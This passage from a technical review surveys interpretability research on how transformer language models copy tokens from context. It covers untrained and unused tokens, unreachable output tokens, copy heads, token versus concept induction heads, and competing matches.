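Lazić and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. One, which they call copy attention, adds a block of heads that take the embeddings of the tokens they attend to and add them, unaltered, to the final vector. If the same vector serves as B's embedding and unembedding, this raises B's score without the model having to carry B through ten layers.

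Early in training, models with copy attention could all solve puzzles containing one untrained name, whether they had trained on 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different names, but only the model with 9,600 names kept the ability. All of them failed when every name in a puzzle was untrained. Lazić and colleagues attribute this at least partly to untrained names having similar vectors. A single untrained name is easy to distinguish from familiar ones, but several untrained names are hard to distinguish from each other because their vectors are nearly the same.

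The other fix was to stop the vectors from drifting. Freezing them at their random starting values let the models handle puzzles containing only untrained names, even without copy attention. Resetting them every 100 steps also worked if the model had copy attention or had trained on enough names.

The result with frozen vectors is the best evidence here for the open-ended reading. A standard transformer can learn a way of copying that extends to tokens it never trained on, as long as their vectors stay as distinct as those of other tokens. But the result doesn't show how much of the original failure came from the vectors being similar, because freezing also stops training from lowering the scores of untrained tokens. Freezing or resetting only the names' vectors worked less well than doing so for the whole vocabulary, for reasons that remain unexplained.

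Frozen vectors are not much use in a general language model. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on web text and found that freezing the vectors raised the loss considerably, presumably because a random vector contains no information about the token's meaning. Copy attention lowered the loss slightly.

Developers could avoid untrained tokens by spelling new names with familiar tokens, much as re-spelling repaired many glitch tokens. In a preliminary experiment, models did well on new names with no more tokens than those they had trained on. They did worse on names just one token longer, which some models tended to cut short.

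### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The developers left 99 of them unused so that others could assign them later. Lazić and colleagues compared these unused tokens with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens in the instruction-tuned models. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

| Model size | Dimensions | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
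|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Unused tokens are more alike than ordinary ones in every model. Lazić and colleagues call this "collapse", but the word really only fits the smallest model. With all vectors scaled to the same length, two typical unused tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model are about half as far apart as two ordinary ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model they are nearly 90% as far apart, which should be enough for a head to distinguish them. The researchers did not test whether any of the four models can copy its unused tokens.

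They did fine-tune the smallest model on logic puzzles with 80 names. It reached about 90% accuracy in around 500 steps when the names were English adjectives or letters, and in about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. At 128 puzzles per step, that is roughly 64,000 puzzles versus 640,000.

The researchers say only that similarity may be the cause, and this caution seems right because the tokens differ in other ways. Unused tokens also start with unembeddings that training has pushed down, while letters have the advantage of being common variable names. Giving the unused tokens fresh random vectors before fine-tuning would show how much the similarity matters. The unused tokens also don't stay untrained for long, because the model trains on them from the first step and the test puzzles use the same 80 names.

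### Random vectors and an ability that fades

Another way to test for open-endedness is to train a model normally and then replace a token's embedding with a random vector. The model can then get the answer only from the structure of the context, and Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, call success on this test "structural in-context learning". They found that several models acquire this ability early in training and then lose it.

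One experiment used copies of BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once, saved at different points in training. The sentences had the form "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. A simple classifier used the model's seventh layer to predict which vector was the noun and which was the adjective. Its accuracy rose early in BERT's training but had dropped to chance by the end. Over the same training, the model relied more and more on memorised facts about words. Given "The happy is dog", later versions tended to treat "happy" as an adjective even though it was in the noun's place.

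Anand and colleagues found a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, using the syllogism

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are

The correct continuation is Z. Accuracy is how often the model gives Z a higher probability than Y, so guessing would score 50%. With ordinary letters, accuracy became nearly perfect. With a random vector as X, it spiked early and later fell below 50%. In GPT-2 large, it was only 2%.

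An induction head would produce a score of 2%, because Y came next the last time "X are" occurred, and the head would copy it. A model that couldn't process X should score nearer 50%. The model may therefore have recognised the random vector but failed at the reasoning. It might also have favoured Y because Y occurs twice in the text and Z once. Either way, the decline in Pythia is poor evidence that copying itself fades.

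A small synthetic task gives better evidence, because the model has to output the new items. After "dog is happy" and the query "dog", for example, the correct output is "happy dog dog". Anand and colleagues trained a six-layer network on this task with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. With random vectors for both words, accuracy peaked early and then fell to zero, whether the training words were equally common or very unequal in frequency. When the frequencies were very unequal, the finished network also failed on the rarest words. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference.

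Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps brought accuracy on random vectors close to 100%, but it also prevented the network from memorising anything about individual words. Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets partway through training, a method they call temporary forgetting. The network kept its ability to handle random vectors and also learned facts about common words.

For GPT-2 large, they used a variant that doesn't require training from scratch. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after every step. Accuracy on the syllogism with a random X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed (from 93.3% to 92.3%). Since the vocabulary's vectors stayed the same, the fine-tuning must have changed how the layers process unfamiliar vectors.

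Lazić and colleagues later tried temporary forgetting on their logic puzzles, with less success. In the standard transformer, performance on untrained names collapsed once the resets stopped. With copy attention, the method worked for all but the smallest set of training names, even though the untrained vectors again reached a similarity of about 0.9.

The two studies' results may differ because they tested different kinds of new tokens. Anand and colleagues inserted fresh random vectors at test time. The untrained tokens of Lazić and colleagues were in the vocabulary throughout, so they were again wrong answers for thousands of training steps after the last reset. The tasks also differ, so this explanation is not certain. But a model could plausibly copy a vector it has never processed and still fail on a reserved token whose score training has pushed down for a long time.

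### Tokens that can never come first

Even if the heads find the right token and copy it accurately, the output layer can make it impossible for that token to win. Consider a model whose final vector has only two dimensions and whose five tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.2, 0.2). For a final vector (x, y), the scores are

x, −x, y, −y and 0.2x + 0.2y

The highest of the first four scores is the larger of |x| and |y|. The fifth score is at most 0.4 times that number, so the fifth token never has the highest score unless x and y are both zero and all five tie.

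Suppose an induction head attends to the fifth token and copies it perfectly, adding ten times the token's own unembedding to an otherwise empty stream. The final vector is (2, 2), so the fifth token scores 0.8, while the first and third score 2 each. A stronger head would widen the gap. The fifth token's probability peaks at 21%, when the final vector is about (0.42, 0.42), but the first and third tokens then have 27% each. A model that samples at random could still output the fifth token sometimes, but one that always picks the most probable token never would.

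The fifth vector can't win because it lies inside the square formed by the other four. If it were (0.6, 0.6), it would lie outside and win at (1, 1) with a score of 1.2. In *Stolen Probability* (2020), Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved that a word can never be the most probable one if the other words' vectors enclose its own in this way. They found evidence of this effect in small recurrent networks, though it began to fade as they increased the number of dimensions to 200.

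In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) checked 150 public models for tokens that can never score highest, whatever the final vector. For each token, they searched for a vector that would make it score highest. They started from the token's own unembedding and, whenever another token scored higher, reflected the vector across the boundary where the two scores are equal. If 2,500 attempts failed, they used linear programming to determine whether any suitable vector exists.

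None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unreachable token. Of 143 translation models, 13 did, all from the same group of developers. The affected tokens were rare and mostly single characters or garbled text. Only two were recognisable word stems, one of them "erecti", left over from misspellings and unusual word forms in medical texts. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same check on two more transformer language models and also found no unreachable words.

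Unreachable tokens are probably rare mainly because the vectors have so many dimensions. Four vectors can easily enclose another in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions almost every vector extends farther than all the others in some direction. Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens among 10,000 randomly chosen vectors once there are more than about 30 dimensions.

The search by Grivas and colleagues needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average in BERT, GPT-2 and similar models. So for most tokens, a final vector pointing along the token's own unembedding already gives that token the highest logit, or comes close. A head that wrote this vector strongly enough would make the model output the token. The version of GPT-2 the researchers checked had no unreachable tokens, so unreachability probably isn't why GPT-2's glitch tokens fail.

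However, a model can fail to produce a token that its output layer allows, if the earlier layers never produce the final vector that token needs. Grivas and colleagues raise this possibility. It is consistent with the logic puzzle results, where the standard transformer avoided untrained names even when the answer required them.

### An output head that points at the context

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi let the model copy a token without using that token's unembedding. They add a second output head that gives each earlier position an attention weight, then sums the weights of all positions holding the same token. If "cat" occurs at two positions with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the copy head gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. It can only predict tokens in the context.

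The model combines the two heads as

p(v) = (1 − g) × p_vocabulary(v) + g × p_copy(v), with g = c × (1 − s)

The ordinary output head sets c, the probability of copying, through an extra "copy" entry in its vocabulary. The copy head can return the prediction to the output head by putting some of its attention, s, on a dummy position, which is useful when nothing in the context is worth copying. Training uses only the usual next-token loss, so the model has to learn when to copy without explicit labels.

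Suppose c is 0.9 and s is 0.1, so g is 0.81. If the copy head gives B 95%, B's final probability is at least about 77%, even if the ordinary head gives it one in a million. This should help with untrained tokens, whose unembeddings are the problem. The copy attention of Lazić and colleagues doesn't help in the same way, because its output still passes through the unembeddings. But Godey and Artzi did not test untrained tokens, and their copy head still has to find the right position, which could be hard if the context contains several tokens with similar embeddings.

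The tests on repeated random sequences used models with 1.7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Models with the copy head predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length, as long as at least some of their other layers could attend to the whole context. Ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew longer. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, half the length of the training texts, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8, which is higher than the 10.8 it would have had if it gave every token the same probability.

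A loss of 13.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in a million for the correct token. The model may simply not have used the first copy, since a model trained on ordinary text assigns most of its probability to common words and so does worse than uniform guessing on random tokens.

Much of the copying also moved from the induction heads to the copy head at the output, which explains the drop from 13–15 induction heads to 4 mentioned earlier. That count covers heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 on sequences of 128 tokens in total. It excludes the copy head, so the drop doesn't mean the model lost its copying mechanism.

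### Where ordinary models lose accuracy

The copy head has its own queries and keys and its own route to the output, so it replaces matching, copying and scoring together. Better copying with this head therefore does not show which of the three was the weak point, or that ordinary induction heads find the right token and the output layer then fails to score it correctly.

Godey and Artzi came closer to isolating the output with a simpler task, in which each sequence repeats a single random symbol, so matching hardly matters. They trained models with 135 million parameters and 576 dimensions on vocabularies of 8,000 to 512,000 symbols. The ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy with the largest vocabulary, whereas the model with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. The ordinary model must therefore fail mostly at copying and scoring, or at learning to do them.

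The largest vocabulary has nearly 900 entries per dimension, which is extreme, though Gemma 3's smallest model has about 230. With the same amount of training, a larger vocabulary also means that each symbol appears in fewer training sequences. An ordinary output layer needs a good vector for every symbol, while the copy head can use the same procedure for all of them. Having too few training examples per symbol could therefore explain some of the failure.

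Godey and Artzi favour an explanation based on training. The loss produces a correction for every token's score, but the output layer compresses these tens of thousands of corrections into a few hundred dimensions before they reach the rest of the network. They measured that the ordinary output layer loses over 99% of this signal's magnitude. The copy head chooses only among positions in the context, so it loses much less, preserving up to 85% early in a text.

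To test this, they let the copy head contribute to predictions but blocked its training signal from reaching the other layers. On ordinary text, the full copy head lowered perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) from 16.34 to 15.85. With the signal blocked, perplexity was 16.22, so only about a quarter of the gain remained. They also trained models on single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257. In these models, the output layer has more dimensions than vocabulary entries and loses none of the signal, and the copy head brought no improvement.

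So most of the benefit seems to come from training the rest of the network better, and only a little from bypassing the output layer during prediction. Both experiments measured loss on ordinary text, in small models with one training run each. Neither measured how well the models copied random tokens, and nobody knows whether the gain is larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

The attention check suggested earlier for rare tokens could locate the errors in an existing model without retraining it. Researchers would sum the induction heads' attention weights for each token, as the copy head does, and compare the sums with the model's output. The same calculation would work for Gemma's 99 unused tokens.

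## Meaningful and meaningless text: two routes for copying

The tests so far don't account for a second kind of copying head, which Feucht and colleagues found in large language models. These heads pass on the meaning of a whole word, even when the tokeniser has split it into several tokens. A model can use both kinds of head to copy ordinary text but only induction heads to copy random tokens, so better copying of ordinary text need not mean that induction heads favour familiar tokens.

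Feucht and colleagues call the two kinds token induction heads and concept induction heads. Token-copying heads and word-copying heads are plainer names for them.

### Telling the two kinds of head apart

Take the word "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The test for word copying has four steps.

1. The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again and finally "w".
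2. The corrupted prompt has different tokens before the line break, so nothing in it shows that "ax" should follow "w".
3. The researchers run the model on the clean prompt and record one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. They insert that output at the same place in the corrupted prompt and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

At the point where the researchers insert the output, the next token due is "w", not "ax". If the head makes "ax" more likely anyway, it has probably passed on something about the whole word. With c₂ as a word's second token,

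word-copying score = average of [P(c₂) with the head's output inserted − P(c₂) without it]

The average covers 1,024 names from a dataset of factual statements. The token-copying score is the causal score described earlier. It uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the rise for the first of them, which is the next token to be copied.

A head might score well on word copying by copying any two consecutive tokens. To test this possibility, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second random token. In every model, the largest effect on that token was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

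However, the effects on names are very small. In Llama-2-7B, the best head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, and the next best raised it by roughly a tenth of that. The scores are useful for ranking heads but are weak evidence that the model depends on those heads.

The researchers scored every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Word-copying heads cluster in the early-to-middle layers, while token-copying heads are more scattered and often lie in late layers. Part of this difference comes from the test. The model predicts "ax" one position after the insertion, and a layer after the head has to carry the information to that position, so a head in the last layer would score zero however well it copied words.

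The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", token-copying heads attend to its first token, "window", and word-copying heads attend to its last, "ane", where the model has usually assembled the word's meaning. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the ends of names correlates at 0.44 with the word-copying score, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that score between heads. The two copying scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, but some heads do both kinds of copying. The third-best token copier in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words.

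### Removing each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten items, followed by a second list that stopped at "10." for the model to complete. The second list repeated the first, translated it, changed its capitalisation, or gave synonyms or antonyms. In the nonsense version, the items were strings of random tokens. There were 1,024 prompts per task. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on other documents. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

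| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without word-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Changing capitalisation | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | large drop |

This is good evidence for two partly independent mechanisms. The model needs the token-copying heads to copy nonsense, but it doesn't need the word-copying heads for exact copying of any kind of text. It needs them only for the tasks in the last row, where it can't simply copy the answer because the answer isn't in the context.

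The scores count only the first token of each answer. In both the English and the nonsense lists, that token comes after "10.", so the lists share the token to be recognised (A) and differ mainly in the token to be output (B). The experiment therefore barely tests whether nonsense is harder to match.

The division is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the word-copying heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the token-copying heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the two mechanisms may still be partly fused in Pythia. It was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Word-copying heads might explain why Pythia models copied common whole words better than tokens from any part of the vocabulary, although the two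 routes are hardest to separate in Pythia.

### Paraphrase instead of copying

Removing 32 token-copying heads, about 3% of all its heads, made Llama-2-7B paraphrase. The researchers showed it a long literary sentence twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. The ablated model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", replaced "in many cases" with "many times" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop, wrote shorter code that does the same thing. The other three models' versions of the code were not equivalent to the original.

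Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. A person with deep dyslexia may read CANARY aloud as "parrot". Their project page also describes the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people cannot read a word without sounding it out.

These are single examples, so they don't show how often a model paraphrases. But they show that the scored list task can make the remaining route look more capable than it is, because the prompt already supplies the numbering and the first nine items. With the same 32 heads removed, Llama-3-8B reproduced a list of ten English words without the numbers, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences containing some of the words, and OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B reproduced none of them.

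A test of copying therefore has to compare exact tokens, because a model that paraphrases could do well on a test that checks only whether the meaning is preserved.

### Meaning that can move between languages

Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 word-copying heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then tended to output the first prompt's word in Chinese, so the heads had carried a meaning that the model could express in another language. For instance, if the Spanish word meant "child", the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

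Function vector heads, which carry information about the task, had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the meaning but switched to English. The same transfer from Spanish–Italian to Japanese–Chinese did not switch the language to Italian. In both Llama models, the same head ranks first for word copying and for function vectors. Removing it may remove information about the task as well as the word, so the drop in translation could overstate how much the model relies on word-copying heads for meaning.

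The heads' weights also suggest that the two kinds handle different information. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the output-value weights of the 80 best word-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and applied the result to the model's vectors for words. They then tested analogies, such as whether subtracting "Greece" from "Athens" and adding "China" gives a vector closest to "Beijing". The transformation raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The weights of the token-copying heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

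### Later tests of the division

Some of the best word-copying heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that word copying may grow out of token copying. But word copying doesn't seem to require strong token copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports that word-copying heads still developed in HAPAX, a model whose training removed the reward for repeating pairs. The researchers also trained a control model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, the control copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so HAPAX's poor copying was not due to having fewer tokens to learn from.

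Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for both routes in a different task. A typical prompt calls a technician "he" and a customer "she", and the model has to choose the right pronoun when the prompt mentions the technician again. The researchers found and removed the heads that retrieve the technician's pronoun, which they regard as copying a concept. They measured each accuracy on 50 examples.

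| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% | 16% | −7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% | 30% | −7 points |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% | 86% | −2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% | 96% | −4 points |

In several models, this depends mostly on a few heads, but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing random heads did just as much damage. Simply repeating pronouns involved many more heads. In OLMo-2-13B, removing 61 of them lowered accuracy only from 68% to 64%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single repetition head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, and Llama-3.1-8B also improved when its repetition heads were removed. The two routes can evidently compete when they lead to different answers.

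This supports the idea of separate groups of heads, but it isn't a close replication. The pronouns were all single tokens, so both routes end in copying "he", "she" or "they" and differ in which earlier pronoun the heads find. Trinley and colleagues also chose their heads with new prompts instead of the two copying scores.

Two other studies offer less direct evidence on the division. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used meaningful sentences to examine the strongest induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had found in Llama-2-7B. The heads' attention was strongest when a repeated list of alternatives kept the same wording, as expected of heads that copy literal tokens. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that repetition after ordinary text differs from repetition after a series of examples, both in token probabilities and in the activity of attention heads. This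 suggests more than one mechanism, though not necessarily the two routes.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B attended as the model read passages from four novels. Only 1.7% of attention went to the token after the current token's previous occurrence, where a classic induction head would attend. This figure excludes attention to "sinks", such as the first token of the text, which absorb attention without contributing much. Most heads mixed several operations, and less than a quarter of the typical head's attention went to its main one.

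Sixteen heads were especially useful for predicting the next token by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Simple rules based only on the text, such as choosing the occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens, achieved a little over half the heads' gain. In almost 80% of the cases where the heads succeeded and the longest-match rule failed, the occurrence they copied from had no preceding token in common with the current position. That occurrence typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person.

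Oskin considers the census consistent with two routes, but it is weak support because it did not involve removing any heads, and attention alone cannot show whether a head passes on a token or a meaning. The more important result here is that heads seem to use content to choose between earlier occurrences of the same token. Meaningful text could therefore also help literal copying by making the right occurrence easier to find.

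### How to isolate the token route

A gap between ordinary text and nonsense can arise even if the token-copying heads treat every token alike. Suppose they get any token right 90% of the time, and the word-copying heads get 80% of tokens in ordinary text right. If their failures are independent and the model succeeds whenever either route does, it gets 98% of tokens right in ordinary text and 90% in nonsense. It then copies 20 tokens perfectly 67% of the time in ordinary text but only 12% of the time in nonsense. (Real heads add to one another's logits and sometimes compete, so the numbers only illustrate the effect.)

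Ordinary text is also easier to predict without copying. HAPAX's best accuracy on repeated Wikipedia text matched its early accuracy on text it had read only once, so Şahin and colleagues attribute that performance to general language ability.

A better comparison would use the same tokens in both conditions. A researcher could take passages of real text and make a shuffled version of each. For both versions, they could measure how much an earlier copy raises the log-odds of the correct tokens, compared with an unrelated passage in the same place. They could then remove the word-copying heads and measure again. If the advantage of the unshuffled text disappeared, it came from the word route. If some of it remained, the token route might work better on meaningful text.

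The test should score only tokens whose preceding token occurs once in the earlier copy, so that the heads don't have to choose between several matches. It should also remove heads only at the position where the model should copy. Feucht and colleagues removed them at every position, and Şahin and colleagues point out that this can disturb previous-token heads, which write the marks that induction heads need. If any of the removed heads also helped to write those marks, some of the failure on nonsense might come from missing marks.

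Shuffling tests the effect of meaningful order but not of familiar tokens. To test familiarity, a researcher would compare common and rare tokens in shuffled sequences, again without the word-copying heads. The safest tokens to use would be word fragments with no meaning of their own, because token-copying heads may also carry the meaning of single-token words.

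## Distractors and competing matches

The copying rule that Olsson and colleagues stated gives a single answer only if A has occurred once before. In ordinary text, A has often occurred several times, each time followed by a different token. For example, "Dr" may come before "Smith", "Jones" and "Patel" on one page, and the rule does not determine which name an induction head should copy after the next "Dr". The head could copy the latest name, the first, the most frequent, or the one whose surroundings best match the current text.

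A distractor is anything in the context that competes with the correct occurrence for attention. Some distractors are repeats of A. They make the rule ambiguous whichever tokens A and B are, so the errors they cause are not evidence that copying depends on content. Other distractors resemble A or B. Errors caused by resemblance depend on content, because some tokens have many lookalikes and others have few. Researchers have studied repeats far more than lookalikes.

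### How attention divides between matches

Suppose A has occurred four times and the matching score is the same for all four successors. If other positions get almost no attention, each successor gets a quarter of it. If a longer matching context adds 3 to the score of the correct successor, its share becomes

e³ / (e³ + 3) = 20.1 / 23.1 = 87%

The other three then get about 4% each.

The difference is even larger at the output. If a token with all of the head's attention gains 12 in logit, it becomes about 160,000 times more likely relative to an unrelated token. With a quarter of the attention, it gains 3 and becomes only about 20 times more likely, so a common word that never followed A could still be more likely. Repeats of A therefore reduce the boost to each candidate and also make the candidates hard to tell apart.

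When the same token follows A more than once, its shares add up. If B followed A three times and C once, a head that attends equally to all four positions raises B by 9 and C by 3, in proportion to how often each followed A.

### How much preceding text the match uses

Real heads give more attention to longer matches. Oskin found that in Mistral-7B, averaged over all heads, a position after a two-token match gets more than twice as much attention as one after a one-token match, and a position after a three-token match gets more still. In each of 13 heads that use earlier text to predict the next token, attention grew with the length of the match, and in some it grew about tenfold from one token to two. Doubling the attention corresponds to adding about 0.7 to the attention score, and a tenfold increase corresponds to adding about 2.3. Among four competing occurrences, the correct one would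 get 40% of the attention with the doubling and 77% with the tenfold increase.

Induction heads in the same model can differ in how long a match they need. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two induction heads in one layer of GPT-2 small by breaking attention outputs into more interpretable features. One head seemed to specialise in matches of at least two tokens, and the other mainly handled single-token matches. This division is tentative, since the researchers inspected only the top ten features for each head.

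The length of the match a model uses probably depends on what its training required. *Repeat After Me* (2024) trained transformers to copy random strings of letters, then tested one on strings that contained the same run of letters twice, usually with a different letter after each run. Accuracy hardly changed for runs of up to four letters but began to fall at five, and the model did about as well as a program that looks up the last five letters. Shorter matches would often have failed on random strings of letters. A string of 300 contains, on average, about 66 pairs of places with the same two letters, but only about 0.1 pairs with the same four. In a short random sequence drawn from tens of thousands of tokens, by contrast, matching a single token is usually enough to find the right place.

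A model can also copy by position, without comparing tokens. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes models that learned to copy segments with either few or many repeated phrases. Those trained on less repetitive text relied more on matching content, and gave it priority over position once at least three preceding tokens matched.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied how five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B use context to select among earlier occurrences of a token. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times but scrambled the words of the third repetition. Two heads that otherwise attended to every repetition barely attended to the scrambled one. A head that used only the current token should have attended to the scrambled repetition too, because it contained the same tokens as the others.

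In a harder test, Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed the model each one three times in mixed order. Every token had several earlier matches, but only those in the same version reliably predicted what came next. Most of the heads attended more to the matching version. One did so only after the first three phrases, which Saanum and Schulz take as a sign that it learns from its errors within the text. A simpler explanation may be that two of the first three phrases in their example order (1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) are new versions, so the head has no earlier copy of them to attend to. The study also covers only a few heads and one phrase, and it measures attention, not whether the model predicted the right token.

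### Patterns with random gaps

*Illusion or Algorithm?* includes a more direct test of whether one matching token is enough. The sequences have the form

P U X T R P V X

and the correct next token is T. P is a pattern of ten random tokens, U and V are two different random gaps of equal length, and R is another ten random tokens. X and T are single tokens, the A and B of the copying rule. X has occurred only once before, with T right after it, so a rule that matches one token gives the right answer however long the gaps are.

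The table shows accuracy for ten-token patterns. The last column repeats the earlier results for a one-token pattern, where only A and B come before the ten random tokens.

| Model | No gap | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 | One-token pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 98.4% | 64.9% | 45.2% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.6% | 86.5% | 76.1% | 53.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 99.9% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 82.2% |
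| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 100.0% | 93.2% | 73.0% | 39.6% |

Changing the tokens just before X makes every model less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B still gets 93.7% right with the longer gap, though, so an exact match on one token is usually enough for it.

Pythia-12B loses another 14 percentage points of accuracy when the gap grows from 5 to 10. If the heads matched a fixed window of two or three tokens, accuracy should drop as soon as there is a gap and then stay level. The match may therefore use tokens more than five places back, but a longer gap also moves the two Xs farther apart and gives the model more evidence that the text has stopped repeating, because the second P is followed by V instead of U. The model may then be less likely to copy when X returns, even if its heads attend to T just as strongly. Recording the heads' attention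 to T would show whether the match itself gets weaker.

The last column supports this caution. With a gap of 10, Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B do worse with the interrupted pattern than with a one-token pattern, while Pythia-2.8B and the instruction-tuned Llama do much better. If an interrupted pattern were useless, the models should do about equally well with both. A longer pattern doesn't reliably help. With 20 tokens in both P and R, Pythia-12B's accuracy at a gap of 10 is 64.8%, lower than with ten tokens in each.

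These results are good evidence that the one-token rule doesn't fully describe what models do. But a rule that compares five preceding tokens can apply to all tokens in the same way, just as a rule that compares one can. The experiment doesn't test whether copying depends on which tokens A and B are, because it used common words in every condition. The same paper's frequency results do test this.

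### Copying and looking up repeated tokens

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) compared strings in which every token is different with strings in which tokens recur. It tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. In some tasks the model had to copy the whole string. In others it received one token from the string and had to name that token's neighbour. If the token occurred several times, the model had to use either its first or its last occurrence.

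The models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, but they were poor at looking up a token's neighbour when that token occurred more than once. This makes sense if the heads match more than one token at a time. A model that is copying has just written the tokens before the repeated one, and these usually identify the right occurrence. A query token alone after a separator has no such context, so the match doesn't determine which occurrence to use, and the model needs some other way to find the first or last one.

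Veitsman and colleagues also used a formal language called C-RASP to predict which tasks a transformer can learn and extend to longer inputs. Looking up the first occurrence should extend, because a head can mark each token that has appeared before, which leaves only the first A unmarked. Looking up the last occurrence and copying repeated tokens should not extend. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200, and the results matched the predictions. The larger models, which had no such fine-tuning, did badly even on first occurrences, so the architecture's limits don't fully explain the difficulty.

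Models did make copying errors in longer text. The researchers asked them to copy randomised mock-Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens, then found where each error began in answers of roughly the right length. Nearly all the errors began at an ambiguous token, one that had more than one successor in the paragraph. Competition between matches would produce this pattern, but how strongly the result supports that explanation depends on how many tokens were ambiguous. If 90% of them were, 90% of errors would begin at one by chance alone.

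Errors on repeated tokens can also come from outside the induction heads. One researcher trained tiny attention-only transformers on 24-letter sequences, each made of one six-letter block shown four times. A one-layer model, modified so that it could form induction heads, had an average loss of 1.24, and a two-layer model had an average loss of 1.40. On sequences with doubled letters, such as A A B B C C, the loss rose to 2.31 in both models, an increase of 86% for the one-layer model and 65% for the two-layer model.

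Doubled letters create competing matches, since both A and B follow A, but this competition can't account for all of the increase in loss. Both models also had a direct path from the current letter to the output that lowered that letter's score, because a letter rarely came twice in a row in training. This path would raise the loss even if the heads worked perfectly. It would also raise the loss in the first block, where there is nothing to copy yet, and the averages appear to include that block.

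### When every token is the same

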